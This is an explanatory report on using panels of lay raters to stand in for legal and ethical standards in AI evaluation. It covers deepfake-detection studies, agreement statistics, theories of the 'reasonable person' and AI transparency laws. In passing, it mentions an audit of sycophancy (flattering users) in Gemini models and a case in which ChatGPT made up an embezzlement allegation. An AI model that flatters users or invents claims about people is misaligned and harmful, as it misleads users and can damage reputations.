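# Panels of ordinary people as stand-ins for legal and ethical standards in AI evaluation

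## What a rater panel measures and what it is taken to show

A rater panel is a group of people who each judge the same material so that their answers can be combined into one verdict. AI developers use panels to find out whether a chatbot's replies are helpful or harmful, and researchers use them to find out whether viewers can tell generated video from camera footage. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of the US judges' manual on scientific evidence, describes how courts accept a similar tool, the consumer survey, as evidence that an advertisement misleads or that buyers confuse one brand with another.

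Panel members are often lay raters, people without special training in the matter they judge. Their answers usually stand in for a normative standard, a rule or ideal that fixes what counts as acceptable, such as "reasonable", "not misleading" or "safe". *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) proposed treating such a panel as a measuring instrument. An engineer who reports a length also knows how finely the ruler can measure, but the paper complained that researchers who score AI systems against crowd ratings rarely report how finely the panel can measure.

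### From a share of answers to a legal conclusion

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 adults 36 short silent clips, half real and half AI-generated. After each clip they asked, "Do you believe this video is real or AI-generated?" None of the viewers worked professionally with AI, computer graphics or video. For clips that a text-to-video system had generated entirely from a written prompt, viewers correctly answered "AI-generated" 43% of the time.

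Suppose a lawyer has to apply a statute to a clip of about this quality. Under the US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), for instance, a computer-made intimate image of an identifiable person is a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic one. (The reasonable person is an imagined person whose conduct or perception a legal test uses as its standard.) The lawyer shows the clip to a panel, 57% call it real, and the lawyer concludes that it meets the definition. This inference is easy to make, but it has more steps than it seems to. Sarfraz and colleagues did not make it, and their clips showed film scenes, history and landscapes.

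The lawyer starts from a standard, the statute's phrase about a reasonable person. The standard implies a target population, the people whose judgment it refers to. Somebody writes a question, puts it to a sample of those people and collects their individual verdicts. An aggregation rule combines the verdicts into one ("the clip looks real if more than half the panel calls it real"), and the lawyer draws a conclusion about the standard from that result. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes the labelling of AI data in much the same way: a team defines a concept, builds an instrument to measure it, applies the instrument, and should then check the quality of the measurements.

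In the video case, nearly every step is open to challenge. Sarfraz and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists and online forums, and people who read online forums may well have seen more generated video than most. Diamond and colleagues describe a similar problem in trademark law, where a survey of runners and spectators at running events would overstate how many shoe buyers recognise a shoe's design. People at such events know shoes unusually well, and nobody could estimate how much this would skew the result. Even a perfect sample of the public would not establish the legal standard, because the law's reasonable person is not the average person. Rane (2024) points out in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the average driver sometimes texts at the wheel, which a reasonable driver would not do.

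The 57% figure for generated clips should be compared with the result for real footage, which the same viewers called real only 64% of the time. For real footage of natural scenery, the figure was about 48%, so a majority rule would have classed it as not real. The share of "real" answers for one kind of clip is therefore weak evidence of whether people can distinguish it from another, and the difference between the two shares is much better evidence. The difference is also statistically safer to rely on. Diamond and colleagues note that volunteer samples generally suffice for comparing randomly assigned conditions but are less reliable for estimating the precise share of a population that holds some view.

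The clips are also a sample, with six from each generation method, two per theme. The study's most striking result is that viewers spotted historical clips that an AI had extended beyond the original frame only 32% of the time. That figure is based on two videos, and recruiting more viewers would not have made up for having so few clips.

### Perception, fact and norm questions

The 87 viewers' answers bear on two questions. The first is whether a clip was generated, which is a question of fact that does not depend on what raters think. The panel failed on this question for text-to-video clips, because most answers were wrong. The second is whether such clips pass for real footage among people like these viewers. People's reactions settle that question, so the wrong answers are evidence that the clips usually passed for real.

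The same division applies to evaluations of chatbots. They can involve questions of perception (whether a chatbot passes for a person), fact (whether its medical advice is correct) or norms (whether its answer violates a rule, such as a content rule, or falls short of an ideal). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws a related distinction among the questions put to raters whose preferences developers use to train language models. Some questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone believes, such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose. Others have answers that a community's beliefs determine, such as whether an expression is offensive. On a third kind, reasonable people go on disagreeing, and neither facts nor shared beliefs settle the matter. Coyne argues that these kinds of question call for different raters, wording and checks, but that developers tend to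 use a single procedure for all of them.

A panel on a perception question needs the right people, and they need to encounter the material roughly as they would in life. Choosing the wrong people is an easy mistake to make. Diamond and colleagues cite a lawsuit over whether a company had misled police departments about its digital-evidence software. The survey in that case reached people who used photographs in their police work but had no influence on buying the software.

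Natural viewing conditions are harder to reproduce, because asking people whether a clip is AI-generated changes how they watch it. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people who first watched clips in order to describe them and then watched others in order to spot AI. When trying to spot AI, they looked at each point in the generated clips for less time and moved their gaze further between points. In one clip, a balloon burst while a stick off to the side turned into two. People describing the clip looked mostly at the balloon, while those trying to spot AI looked more at the sticks. Sarfraz and colleagues encouraged even closer scrutiny by telling viewers to attend to edge artifacts and letting them replay each clip as often as they liked. Their 57% is probably lower than the share of people who would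 take the same clip for real while scrolling past it, though the missing sound could shift the figure either way.

A bigger and better-balanced panel does not remove this problem. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 973 US adults by quota to match the population on age, gender and race, and found that 62.5% of judgments were correct, compared with 60% in the smaller study. Participants in both studies knew the task in advance. Both panels also saw clips from 2025 generators, and such results go out of date quickly.

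On a question of fact, a majority vote tends to be more accurate than a single rater if each rater is right more often than chance and their errors are unrelated, because the mistakes then tend to cancel out. When each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger panel only makes the wrong answer look more certain. This would happen with the extended historical clips, where two answers in three were wrong. A larger panel also doesn't help when raters share an error, so a hundred people who have all picked up the same mistaken belief about a painkiller are about as reliable as one of them. For medical tasks, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) therefore rules out labellers without medical training, but it holds that every member's view matters when a community sets its own norms.

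The usual way to check that a panel beats chance is to mix in items with known answers, often from experts. This works only to the extent that those items resemble the rest, and experts also make mistakes. Harvey and colleagues observe that if the right answer were available for every item, nobody would need the panel.

To answer a norm question, a panel must know the rule, and there must be some reason its members' judgment should count. It can be hard to see when raters lack that knowledge. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, had five people rate 73 responses. The raters treated refusing a request and not flattering the user as nearly the same thing, while an AI judge scoring the same responses treated them as almost unrelated. The study leaves open which reading is right, and its panel was not independent,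 but if raters understand a rule about flattery as a rule about refusing, they are applying a different rule.

Coyne offers three possible reasons why raters' judgment should count. Raters may extend the judgment of the system's designers to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers may overrule them at will. They may supply evidence, either of a fact or of what a community thinks. Or they may hold a kind of authority, as a randomly chosen and representative group to which the developer has agreed to defer. He finds it implausible that a lone annotator has such authority, and even a group's authority depends on how the developer chose its members and what the developer promised them.

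The choice affects what a developer can honestly report. In one well-known OpenAI project, which Coyne discusses, the researchers screened the raters they hired for agreement with their own labels, with a soft cut-off at 75%. This screening is sensible if the raters are there to apply the company's views, but it would invalidate any claim that their verdicts show what the public finds acceptable, because it filtered out much of the disagreement.

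### Validity, reliability and kappa

Validity is the degree to which a panel's verdict measures the standard it is meant to measure. Reliability is the degree to which the verdict would be the same with other raters of the same kind. Validity is hard to establish directly, so people look for signs of it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several: whether an evaluation covers the whole concept or just the easy part, whether its scores correlate with an outside criterion, and whether they correlate with related measures but not with unrelated ones. Reliability is much easier to quantify, and the most commonly reported measure is agreement between raters.

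Raw agreement flatters a panel, because two people who label at random will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *p*ₒ for the share of items on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ for the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. *The Culture Within* (2026) has convenient figures for a norm question, namely whether a language model's response was aligned with a documented cultural norm. People gave 105 labels, and the researchers set these against the labels of an AI judge. The published percentages imply these counts:

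| | Judge: aligned | Judge: not aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: aligned | 49 | 13 | 62 |
| Person: not aligned | 2 | 41 | 43 |
| Total | 51 | 54 | 105 |

The people and the judge agreed on 49 + 41 = 90 labels, so *p*ₒ is 90/105, or 0.857. The people chose "aligned" 59.0% of the time and the judge 48.6%. By chance, both would choose it with probability 0.590 × 0.486 = 0.287 and both would reject it with probability 0.410 × 0.514 = 0.211, so *p*ₑ is about 0.497. Kappa is then (0.857 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497), or 0.72. Kappa does not show that the judge was stricter in 13 of the 15 disagreements.

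The correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare, as rule violations usually are. Suppose two raters check 100 chatbot answers, each flags five, and they never flag the same one. They agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but kappa is slightly below zero.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, to incomplete data and to scales as well as labels. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Welty and colleagues computed it for a widely used set of 353 word pairs whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 10, and got 0.59, just under the 0.6 that linguists commonly want before publishing. When new raters scored the pairs under the original guidelines, alpha was again 0.59, but this agreement within each panel did not show whether the two panels agreed with each other. The average score for the pair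 "Arafat" and "peace" had fallen from 6.73 to 1.19, presumably because the name's associations had changed over the years.

Conversely, the share of raters who give an answer can be reliable even when raters disagree, which matters for perception questions. If 57% of a population would call a clip real, random panels of a thousand will consistently produce a figure close to 57%. Yet two raters drawn from that population will match only about 51% of the time, and kappa will be near zero. Coyne therefore considers agreement statistics inappropriate when a panel is meant to reflect the spread of views in a population.

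When low agreement is a real fault, the remedy depends on the source. Retraining raters, for example, will not help if the video they are judging contains no visible flaw. Harvey and colleagues distinguish careless raters from unclear instructions, material that lacks the information needed for an answer, differences in values, and raters who are the wrong sort of judge for the job, such as an AI system asked for human preferences.

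### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Raters can agree closely even when their judgments have no validity. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers about drug doses. Half are correct, and half are written in a confident tone, but the tone is unrelated to whether an answer is correct. Two lay raters both trust the confident tone. Each marks 50 answers as correct, and they differ on only four. Their kappa is 0.92, which is high enough for most journals, but each rater is right only about half the time, no better than chance. Adding fifty more raters who trust the same tone would keep agreement high without improving accuracy.

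Teams can also produce this result by trying to improve their agreement. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had been coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as repeated references to a woman wanting sex. Coders could not agree whether an interrupted exchange counted once or three times, so the team enlarged the unit of text, expecting agreement to rise. Three references then counted as one, although a jury is likely to take more from something it hears five times than from something it hears once. Most of the annotation managers in the study tried to reach high agreement because they felt they needed the figure for outsiders to accept their data, though they acknowledged that it did not mean the labels were correct.

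## Whether "reasonable" means average, ideal or something between

Raters who agree that an AI system behaved reasonably may mean different things by the word. Some may mean that most people would have done the same, others that it was the right thing to do. The difference matters for Rane's proposal, in the paper with the texting driver, that developers design and test AI systems against the law's reasonable person standard. Courts use versions of that standard to decide whether a driver was careless, whether a contract offer is still open and whether a criminal trial has taken too long. Legal scholars still disagree about whether the standard refers to how people behave or to how they should behave.

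### Common practice, good conduct and the Hand formula

On a statistical theory, reasonable conduct is what people commonly do, so anyone who takes as much care as the average person has taken enough. Scholars often attribute this view to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 of a "certain average of conduct". In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) thinks Holmes meant the habits of prudent people, which is a higher standard.

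The statistical theory has few defenders today, because common practice can be bad. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, the defendant had sent out a tugboat without a reliable radio and argued that common practice should decide whether this was negligent. Judge Learned Hand disagreed, writing that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device and that some precautions are so important that skipping them is inexcusable even when everyone does it. By the same reasoning, if no company tested its chatbot for dangerous medical advice, skipping the test would still be unreasonable.

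On a prescriptive theory, reasonable conduct is good conduct, whatever most people do. Prescriptive theorists disagree about what makes conduct good, and their candidates include fairness, virtue and the values of the community. The most exact version is economic and uses a formula that Judge Hand set out in a later case, in 1947. B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is how much more likely the harm becomes without it, and L is the size of the loss if the harm happens. Leaving out the precaution is unreasonable if

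B < P × L

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers questions about doses, and paying a pharmacist to review its answers would cost $30,000 a year. Skipping the review raises the chance of a serious poisoning that year by two percentage points, and a poisoning would cause $2 million in harm. P × L is then 0.02 × $2,000,000, or $40,000, which is more than the review costs, so the pharmacy acts unreasonably if it skips the review. If the review cost $50,000, skipping it would be reasonable under the formula, even if every other pharmacy in the country paid for one.

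The third option is a hybrid theory, in which what is reasonable depends on both common practice and good practice. Tobia defends it with examples from criminal law. The defence of duress excuses people who commit a crime under threat, provided that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. If most people are weak-willed, the law still requires more firmness than most people have, but it does not require heroism. Provocation is harder still for a purely prescriptive theory to explain, because a killer whom the victim reasonably provoked may be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder, even though an ideal person would not have killed anyone.

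### Estimates of the average, the ideal and the reasonable

Tobia tested the theories by asking people to estimate quantities. In the experiment closest to legal practice, he recruited 217 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and asked about 13 quantities, such as how many days someone takes to accept a business contract that sets no deadline. Separate groups estimated the average, ideal and reasonable quantities. A fourth group estimated the "legally reasonable" quantity after reading how jurors use the idea. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the legally reasonable. The legally reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance. In two earlier experiments on everyday quantities, such as hours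 of television, the intermediate pattern appeared for 17 and 18 of 20 quantities.

The average may matter less than these counts suggest. In the group that read no legal explanation, the ideal alone predicted the reasonable figure almost as well as the ideal and the average together. In the group that read the explanation, both clearly contributed, though the ideal still had more weight.

A mean of 10 weeks also doesn't show that anybody thinks 10 weeks is reasonable. If seven in ten people took "reasonable" to mean ideal and answered 7, and the other three took it to mean average and answered 17, the mean would be 10 even though nobody gave that answer.

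Medians are harder to explain away like this (in the example just given, the median would be 7). In 2025, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, reported medians for 33 such quantities from 2,351 people in ten countries. Again, separate groups estimated the average, the ideal and the legally reasonable amount. Some of their results were:

| Quantity and country | Average | Legally reasonable | Ideal |
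|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial, Germany | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial, Lithuania | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Loud events a year at a football field near homes, Italy | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Loud events a year at a football field near homes, US | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters, Germany | 36 | 48 | 55 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters, US | 24 | 24 | 24 |

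In every country except India, the reasonable median lay between the average and ideal medians, or equalled one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. A group of 53 Polish legal experts showed the same pattern as lay people.

Counting ties in this way favors the hybrid theory. Brazilians put both the average and the reasonable amount of daily television at three hours and the ideal at two, which the statistical theory explains just as well. Without ties, Lithuania's share drops from 100% to 48.5% and India's from 30% to zero, but the share stays above half everywhere else. The Indian respondents gave a higher figure for the ideal percentage of bullied pupils than for the average, so many of them may have misunderstood the questions.

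The table is poor evidence about national attitudes. Tobia and colleagues recruited participants through commercial survey panels in some countries and through word of mouth or extra credit for students in others, and at least one question changed its meaning in translation. Comparisons within a country are safer, because all three groups came from the same source and read the same language. A team that wants to know what Italians consider reasonable would still have to ask a representative sample of Italians, because even if people everywhere combine the average and the ideal in the same way, they start from different averages and ideals.

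### Custom, cost and the chance of harm

These estimates are weak evidence about the Hand formula, since nobody told the respondents what a shorter trial delay would cost. Jaeger (2021) tested the formula directly in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*. In his first experiment, 99 US residents read about accidents and decided whether the defendant had been negligent. Jaeger told some that 10% of people in the defendant's position would have taken the missing precaution, and others that 90% would have. He also varied whether the precaution was worth its cost. What other people would have done affected the verdicts, but the balance of costs and benefits did not. The result held in a second experiment, in which he varied the two kinds of information by similar amounts.

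Jaeger's instructions to participants may have influenced the result, because they defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care", which sounds like a question about custom. Tobia and colleagues reply that real jury instructions use similar words and rarely, if ever, mention the Hand formula. This is a good reason to expect real jurors to lean towards custom, but a weaker reason to think that the word "reasonable" would have the same effect on its own. Training also matters. When Jaeger tried his materials on a small class of law and economics students, almost all of them applied the economic standard.

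Jaeger has since found that lay people do give costs some weight. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025) reports five experiments in which 1,046 participants learned, in plain language, the cost of a precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the potential loss. They judged defendants more harshly when the precaution would have been worth its cost. They also judged defendants more harshly as the risk rose, especially the probability of harm, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. The effect of risk persisted even when Jaeger told participants exactly what the cost-benefit analysis recommended.

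In the pharmacy example, a 2% chance of a $2 million harm and a 20% chance of a $200,000 harm both give a P × L of $40,000, so the Hand formula treats them alike. Jaeger's results suggest that lay people would condemn the pharmacy more strongly in the second case. He connects this with Kantian theories of negligence, which start from the idea that people are free and equal and that nobody may treat others merely as a means. On the strictest of these theories, it is unreasonable to expose people to a significant risk without their consent, whatever it would cost to remove it.

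If the standard for an AI system is cost-justified care, a lay panel is the wrong way to reach the final verdict. An evaluator would do better to estimate the probability and size of the harm, multiply them, and compare the result with the cost of precautions. A panel might still help estimate the size of the harm (L), since people can say how bad they would find it.

### The person that raters imagine

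Raters asked about a reasonable person, rather than a reasonable amount, must also decide whom to imagine. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg studied this choice in *How to make a reasonable person*. They wrote 11 stories in which somebody causes harm, and listed 15 features of each defendant, covering demographics, habits and personality, and actions. In one story, Nadia shoots her husband, who has been to jail for abusing her, after he comes home drunk and starts hitting her. The features included that Nadia is 34, that she is organised, and that she did not seek help after an earlier visit to the emergency room.

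One group of 50 people picked the features of a defendant that a reasonable person in the same situation would share, and another group of 50 picked those that a reasonable person would not have. The first group kept 59% of the features, while the second rejected only 6%, nearly all of them actions. People tended to keep features that others had rated as normal and to reject those that were abnormal and under the defendant's control. They seem to imagine a reasonable person by starting from the defendant and correcting the unusual things the defendant chose to do. If so, common practice affects their judgment even when nobody mentions it.

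Another group rated how appropriate different people would be as the standard, on a scale from 0 to 100. A generic reasonable person scored 68 on average. Standards that shared one of the defendant's demographic features, such as "a reasonable woman" in Nadia's case, averaged 55. Many of the ratings behind that 55 were near one end of the scale or the other, so the average does not mean that people were lukewarm. Wu and colleagues have not yet worked out whether people disagreed with each other or all favoured some features and rejected others.

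Raters who judge an AI system have no human defendant to base a comparison on. One rater may compare a chatbot's reply about chest pain with what a reasonable doctor would say, and another with what a reasonable friend would say. They may then disagree about the reply only because they used different comparisons. An evaluator can prevent this by naming the comparison in the question, but must then justify that choice.

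### "Reasonable" as a word of praise

Evidence from ordinary language favours the prescriptive theory. Baumgartner and Kneer (2023), in *The meaning of ‘reasonable’*, collected Reddit comments that joined two adjectives with "and", as in "a reasonable and careful driver". People usually pair praise with praise and neutral words with neutral words, so the adjectives paired with a word are a clue to its type. They trained a classifier on 44 adjectives of three types: evaluative words, such as "generous", which praise or criticise by their meaning; descriptive words, such as "wooden", which do not; and "value-associated" words, such as "sunny", which describe something that people often happen to like or dislike. The classifier labelled 53% of the uses of "reasonable" as evaluative, 30% as value-associated and 17% as descriptive. For "ordinary" and "average", which lawyers often use to explain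 "reasonable", it labelled about 84% of uses as descriptive.

Baumgartner and Kneer regard this as evidence against the hybrid theory as well as the statistical one. They interpret the hybrid theory as the claim that "reasonable" is value-associated, but acknowledge that its supporters may want to define the theory differently. Those supporters have a good answer, which is that "reasonable" could be a term of approval whose threshold depends partly on common practice. "Generous", which is on the study's own list of evaluative words, works this way. Calling a tip generous praises it, but how large a generous tip has to be depends on what other diners leave.

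The classifier is also less trustworthy than its 91% accuracy suggests. That figure comes from comments containing the same 44 adjectives as the training data, so it does not show how well the classifier handles new words. Some of its labels for new words are odd. It classed "prudent" as mostly descriptive, and "unreasonable" as mostly value-associated even though it had put "reasonable" in a different class. Still, the findings make it hard to argue that "reasonable" just means "average", and they give evaluators a reason not to swap the two words in questions to raters.

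### Whether a poll can settle the matter

All of this research concerns what people think is reasonable. On a purely normative view of the standard, people can be wrong about what is reasonable, however many of them agree. Lord Reed took this position in a 2014 UK Supreme Court judgment. The reasonable person is known in Britain as "the man on the Clapham omnibus", after a bus route to a London suburb. Lord Reed wrote that if a party called real passengers as witnesses, their evidence about what they would have done would be "beside the point", even if they were all reasonable men, because applying the standard is the court's job. The legal scholar Peter Westen gives the underlying reason, which is that average conduct can be wrong, as Rane's texting driver illustrates.

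Tobia replies that this argument shows only that common practice cannot settle what is reasonable by itself, not that common practice is irrelevant. For some standards it is plainly relevant. An advertisement is unlawful if it would mislead a reasonable consumer, and it would be strange for a court to consider only what ought to mislead people and ignore what does. Some American courts require a consumer survey or similar evidence. Lord Reed himself accepted that a court may need evidence about the circumstances in which it applies the standard, and what users understand a chatbot to be promising could be one such circumstance.

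Experts do not generally hold the purely normative view either. Tobia and colleagues cite a survey that asked more than 600 American law professors what should inform legal judgments of reasonableness. About 84% accepted or leaned towards what is ordinary or customary, 70% towards what is good and 40% towards what is efficient, so at least half favoured both custom and goodness, which is consistent with the hybrid theory.

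Another reply is that lay jurors usually decide what is reasonable in American negligence cases, with little guidance, so research on lay judgment can help predict their verdicts. Such predictions are useful to a company assessing its legal risk, but they do not show that the verdicts will be right. A jury's verdict also has force because the law assigns the decision to the jury, and a panel has no such authority.

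Lay judgments also contain errors that nobody would want in a standard. In a 1996 experiment that Tobia and colleagues describe, mock jurors assessed the same decision by a therapist about a potentially dangerous patient. Of those who learned that the patient later became violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% of those who learned that no violence had followed. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, accepts that finding and removing such biases is important, but argues that the concept left afterwards would be an intermediate standard that combines what people do with what they should do. He also argues that the experiments count against both intuitive cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral ideal.

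This answers critics who think that psychology can only discredit lay judgment. It does not fully answer Lord Reed, because somebody has to decide which influences are biases. Some researchers defend the tendency to judge people by results, arguing that punishing bad outcomes teaches people to take care. Anyone who corrects a panel's verdict for bias must take a side in that dispute, and more polling would not resolve it. The normative objection therefore succeeds against treating a panel's verdict as settling what is reasonable, but it is much weaker against using the verdict as one piece of evidence.

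### Three questions, three numbers

Whether an AI system passes can depend on which question the panel is asked. Suppose a German property company's AI agent schedules repairs and gives tenants 40 hours' notice before anyone enters their home. By the German medians in the table, that is better than average practice (36 hours) but short of what people consider legally reasonable (48) or ideal (55). If the company reports only that its agent met a lay panel's standard, readers cannot tell which standard it means.

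What the evaluator should ask the panel depends on the purpose of the standard. If the agent only has to match current practice, the evaluator needs the average, and should take it from landlords' records where possible, because people's beliefs about what is typical can be mistaken. If the company has promised its tenants the best possible service, the evaluator needs the ideal. If the aim is to predict how lay jurors would see the matter, the evaluator should ask raters what is reasonable, in the words a court would use.

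An evaluator who wants to take the answer from the law will have to look up the particular rule. In American constitutional law, for example, Garrett's *Constitutional Reasonableness* finds that judges use competing versions of the standard, some based on custom and others on utility, and that for some rights they use more than one at once. Where the rule leaves the choice open, it is worth putting each of the three questions to a separate group. For American landlords, all three answers were 24 hours, so an agent that gave 40 hours of notice would pass under any of the theories. In Germany, the evaluator would have to choose a theory and defend the choice.

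## How AI laws define the ordinary observer

Several AI laws make a duty or a crime depend on what an imagined person would see or believe, but they don't all imagine the same person. The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* and California's law on companion chatbots both use a reasonable person. The EU's AI Act uses an average member of the audience to decide whether a chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and a different test for deepfakes. Defamation and advertising law, which are much older, now apply to chatbots too, and each has an imagined reader or consumer of its own. (So does copyright, whose ordinary observer compares a copy with an original.)

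### Images that pass for authentic

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a digital forgery of an identifiable adult without that person's consent, if the publisher intends harm or causes it. An intimate image counts as a forgery only if a reasonable person viewing it "as a whole" would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

This is mainly a question of perception, but the wording leaves much for courts to settle. The phrase "as a whole" helps a prosecutor when the only flaw is a misshapen finger at the edge of the picture. It could also help a defendant who put a large "AI-generated" caption across the image, because the caption is part of the whole. The words "of the individual" leave unclear how much the reasonable person knows about the individual depicted. A forgery that leaves out a tattoo might fool strangers but not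 the victim's sister, so a panel of strangers and a panel of friends could reach opposite verdicts.

"Indistinguishable" is ambiguous too. On a strict reading, an image is no longer indistinguishable once viewers do even slightly better than chance. In the video study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers judged real footage to be real only seven percentage points more often than they did text-to-video clips, and a defence lawyer could argue that even this gap shows people can distinguish the two. On a looser reading, an image is indistinguishable if a reasonable viewer would take it for real. The looser reading suits the law's purpose better, since an image that fools most viewers can ruin someone's reputation even if a few spot the fake.

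Prosecutors must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes. That standard sets how sure jurors must be, but it doesn't specify what share of viewers must be fooled. Jurors could be certain that 60% of people would think an image is real and still have to decide whether 60% is enough.

The Act also requires websites that host users' content to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Congressional Research Service notes that this duty may not cover forgeries, because that part of the Act mentions only "intimate visual depictions". But if courts decide that forgeries count as intimate visual depictions, a victim might be able to get even a crude fake removed, whether or not it would fool a reasonable person.

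### Chatbots that pass for human

California's SB 243, which AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) reproduces in full, covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service. If a reasonable person interacting with the chatbot "would be misled to believe" that it is human, the operator must give clear notice that it is not.

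Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of systems and starts from the opposite default. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Suppose 100 people chat with a companion bot, and 20 think it was human, 50 think it was AI and 30 can't tell. A Californian operator could argue that no notice is due, since only a fifth of the users were misled. A European provider could hardly argue that the bot's nature was obvious when half the users failed to recognise it. Because the 30 undecided people help the operator's case but hurt the provider's, an evaluator who makes everyone choose between "human" and "AI" loses information needed to apply either test.

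Both laws depend on how users perceive the bot and on whether that perception is reasonable. Users' reactions show how many of them take the bot for a person, but somebody must still decide whether a user who overlooked the word "AI" in the app's name was being reasonable. In California the operator makes that judgment first. A user who suffers an injury can then sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court may disagree with the operator.

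California has a separate rule for children. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI, regardless of what a reasonable person would think, and must by default repeat the reminder at least every three hours in long conversations. The reasonable person therefore doesn't have to be defined as more gullible when children use the product. The EU instead takes children into account when defining the ordinary observer.

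### The average member of the audience

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how to apply the "obvious" exception. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point. A provider relying on the exception must demonstrate that it applies.

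The provider first identifies the audience, which includes the people the system is meant for and anyone else likely to use it. It then asks how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is, given the setting, people's experience with AI, and social and linguistic factors. Finally, it asks whether that person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI.

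A bank may design a support chatbot on its public website for existing customers, but it can foresee that pensioners and teenagers opening a first account will use it too. Under the guidelines, the presence of children, older people or people with disabilities lowers the knowledge and care that the provider may expect of the average member of the audience. A professional audience can raise it. The Commission gives the example of a coding assistant available only to professional developers, who have no reason to expect a human and can easily tell that the suggestions come from AI. Helpdesk chatbots whose replies users may mistake for a person's are not exempt from the notice requirement, so the bank would have to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

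The Commission reads the exception narrowly because it takes away people's right to be told. It adds that knowing chatbots exist is different from recognising one in a conversation, and that recognising one is becoming harder. It would therefore limit the exception to cases where an average person has "almost no doubt left".

The guidelines are less consistent about what "average" means. They rule out the exception for systems open to the public if the users include vulnerable people to whom the AI is less obvious. Suppose such a system has 900 adult users, 95% of whom recognise it as AI, and 100 child users, 40% of whom do. About 90% of all users recognise it, so a provider might conclude that the average user has little doubt. The exception still would not apply, because 60 of the children don't recognise the AI, and adding more adults would not change that. The Commission's own video-game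 example fits this stricter rule, since it requires that a game character's artificial nature be obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones. The average person therefore matters mostly for closed audiences, such as a company's trained staff.

A representative panel of 100 of these users would include about ten children, too few to estimate reliably how many children are mistaken. The evaluator would need to recruit extra children and report their answers separately.

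### Deepfakes and the viewers most easily misled

Under Article 50(4), organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes must label them. Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as a picture, sound recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles something or someone real and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition doesn't mention a reasonable or average person. Accordingly, the European Commission rejects the average person for this test in its guidelines and tells publishers to consider the different groups who may foreseeably see the content. Content that would mislead children, older people or others with little experience of AI may count as a deepfake, even if most viewers would recognise it as fake.

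The audience's expectations also matter. AI-generated background scenery in a film probably won't count as a deepfake, even if viewers can't tell it from real scenery, because nobody expects a film's scenery to be authentic. A wholly AI-generated actor probably would count. A test based only on whether viewers can tell the images from real ones, like the US forgery test, would treat the scenery and the actor alike.

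The Commission limits the audience to people the publisher can foresee. A company that shows a video only to its newsletter subscribers doesn't have to consider everyone who might later see a leaked copy. The subject of a deepfake doesn't have to be real, but it must be something that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented politician can therefore be a deepfake, while a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not.

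A panel that watches a piece of content in its intended setting can help show whether particular groups would believe it, which is a question of perception. How large the misled group must be is a question of norms, and the guidelines give no figure. The publisher makes the first judgment. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

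### Readers of a chatbot's false statements

In defamation cases, courts consider how a reasonable reader would understand a statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court applied this test to ChatGPT's output. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked the chatbot to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and the summary included a made-up allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

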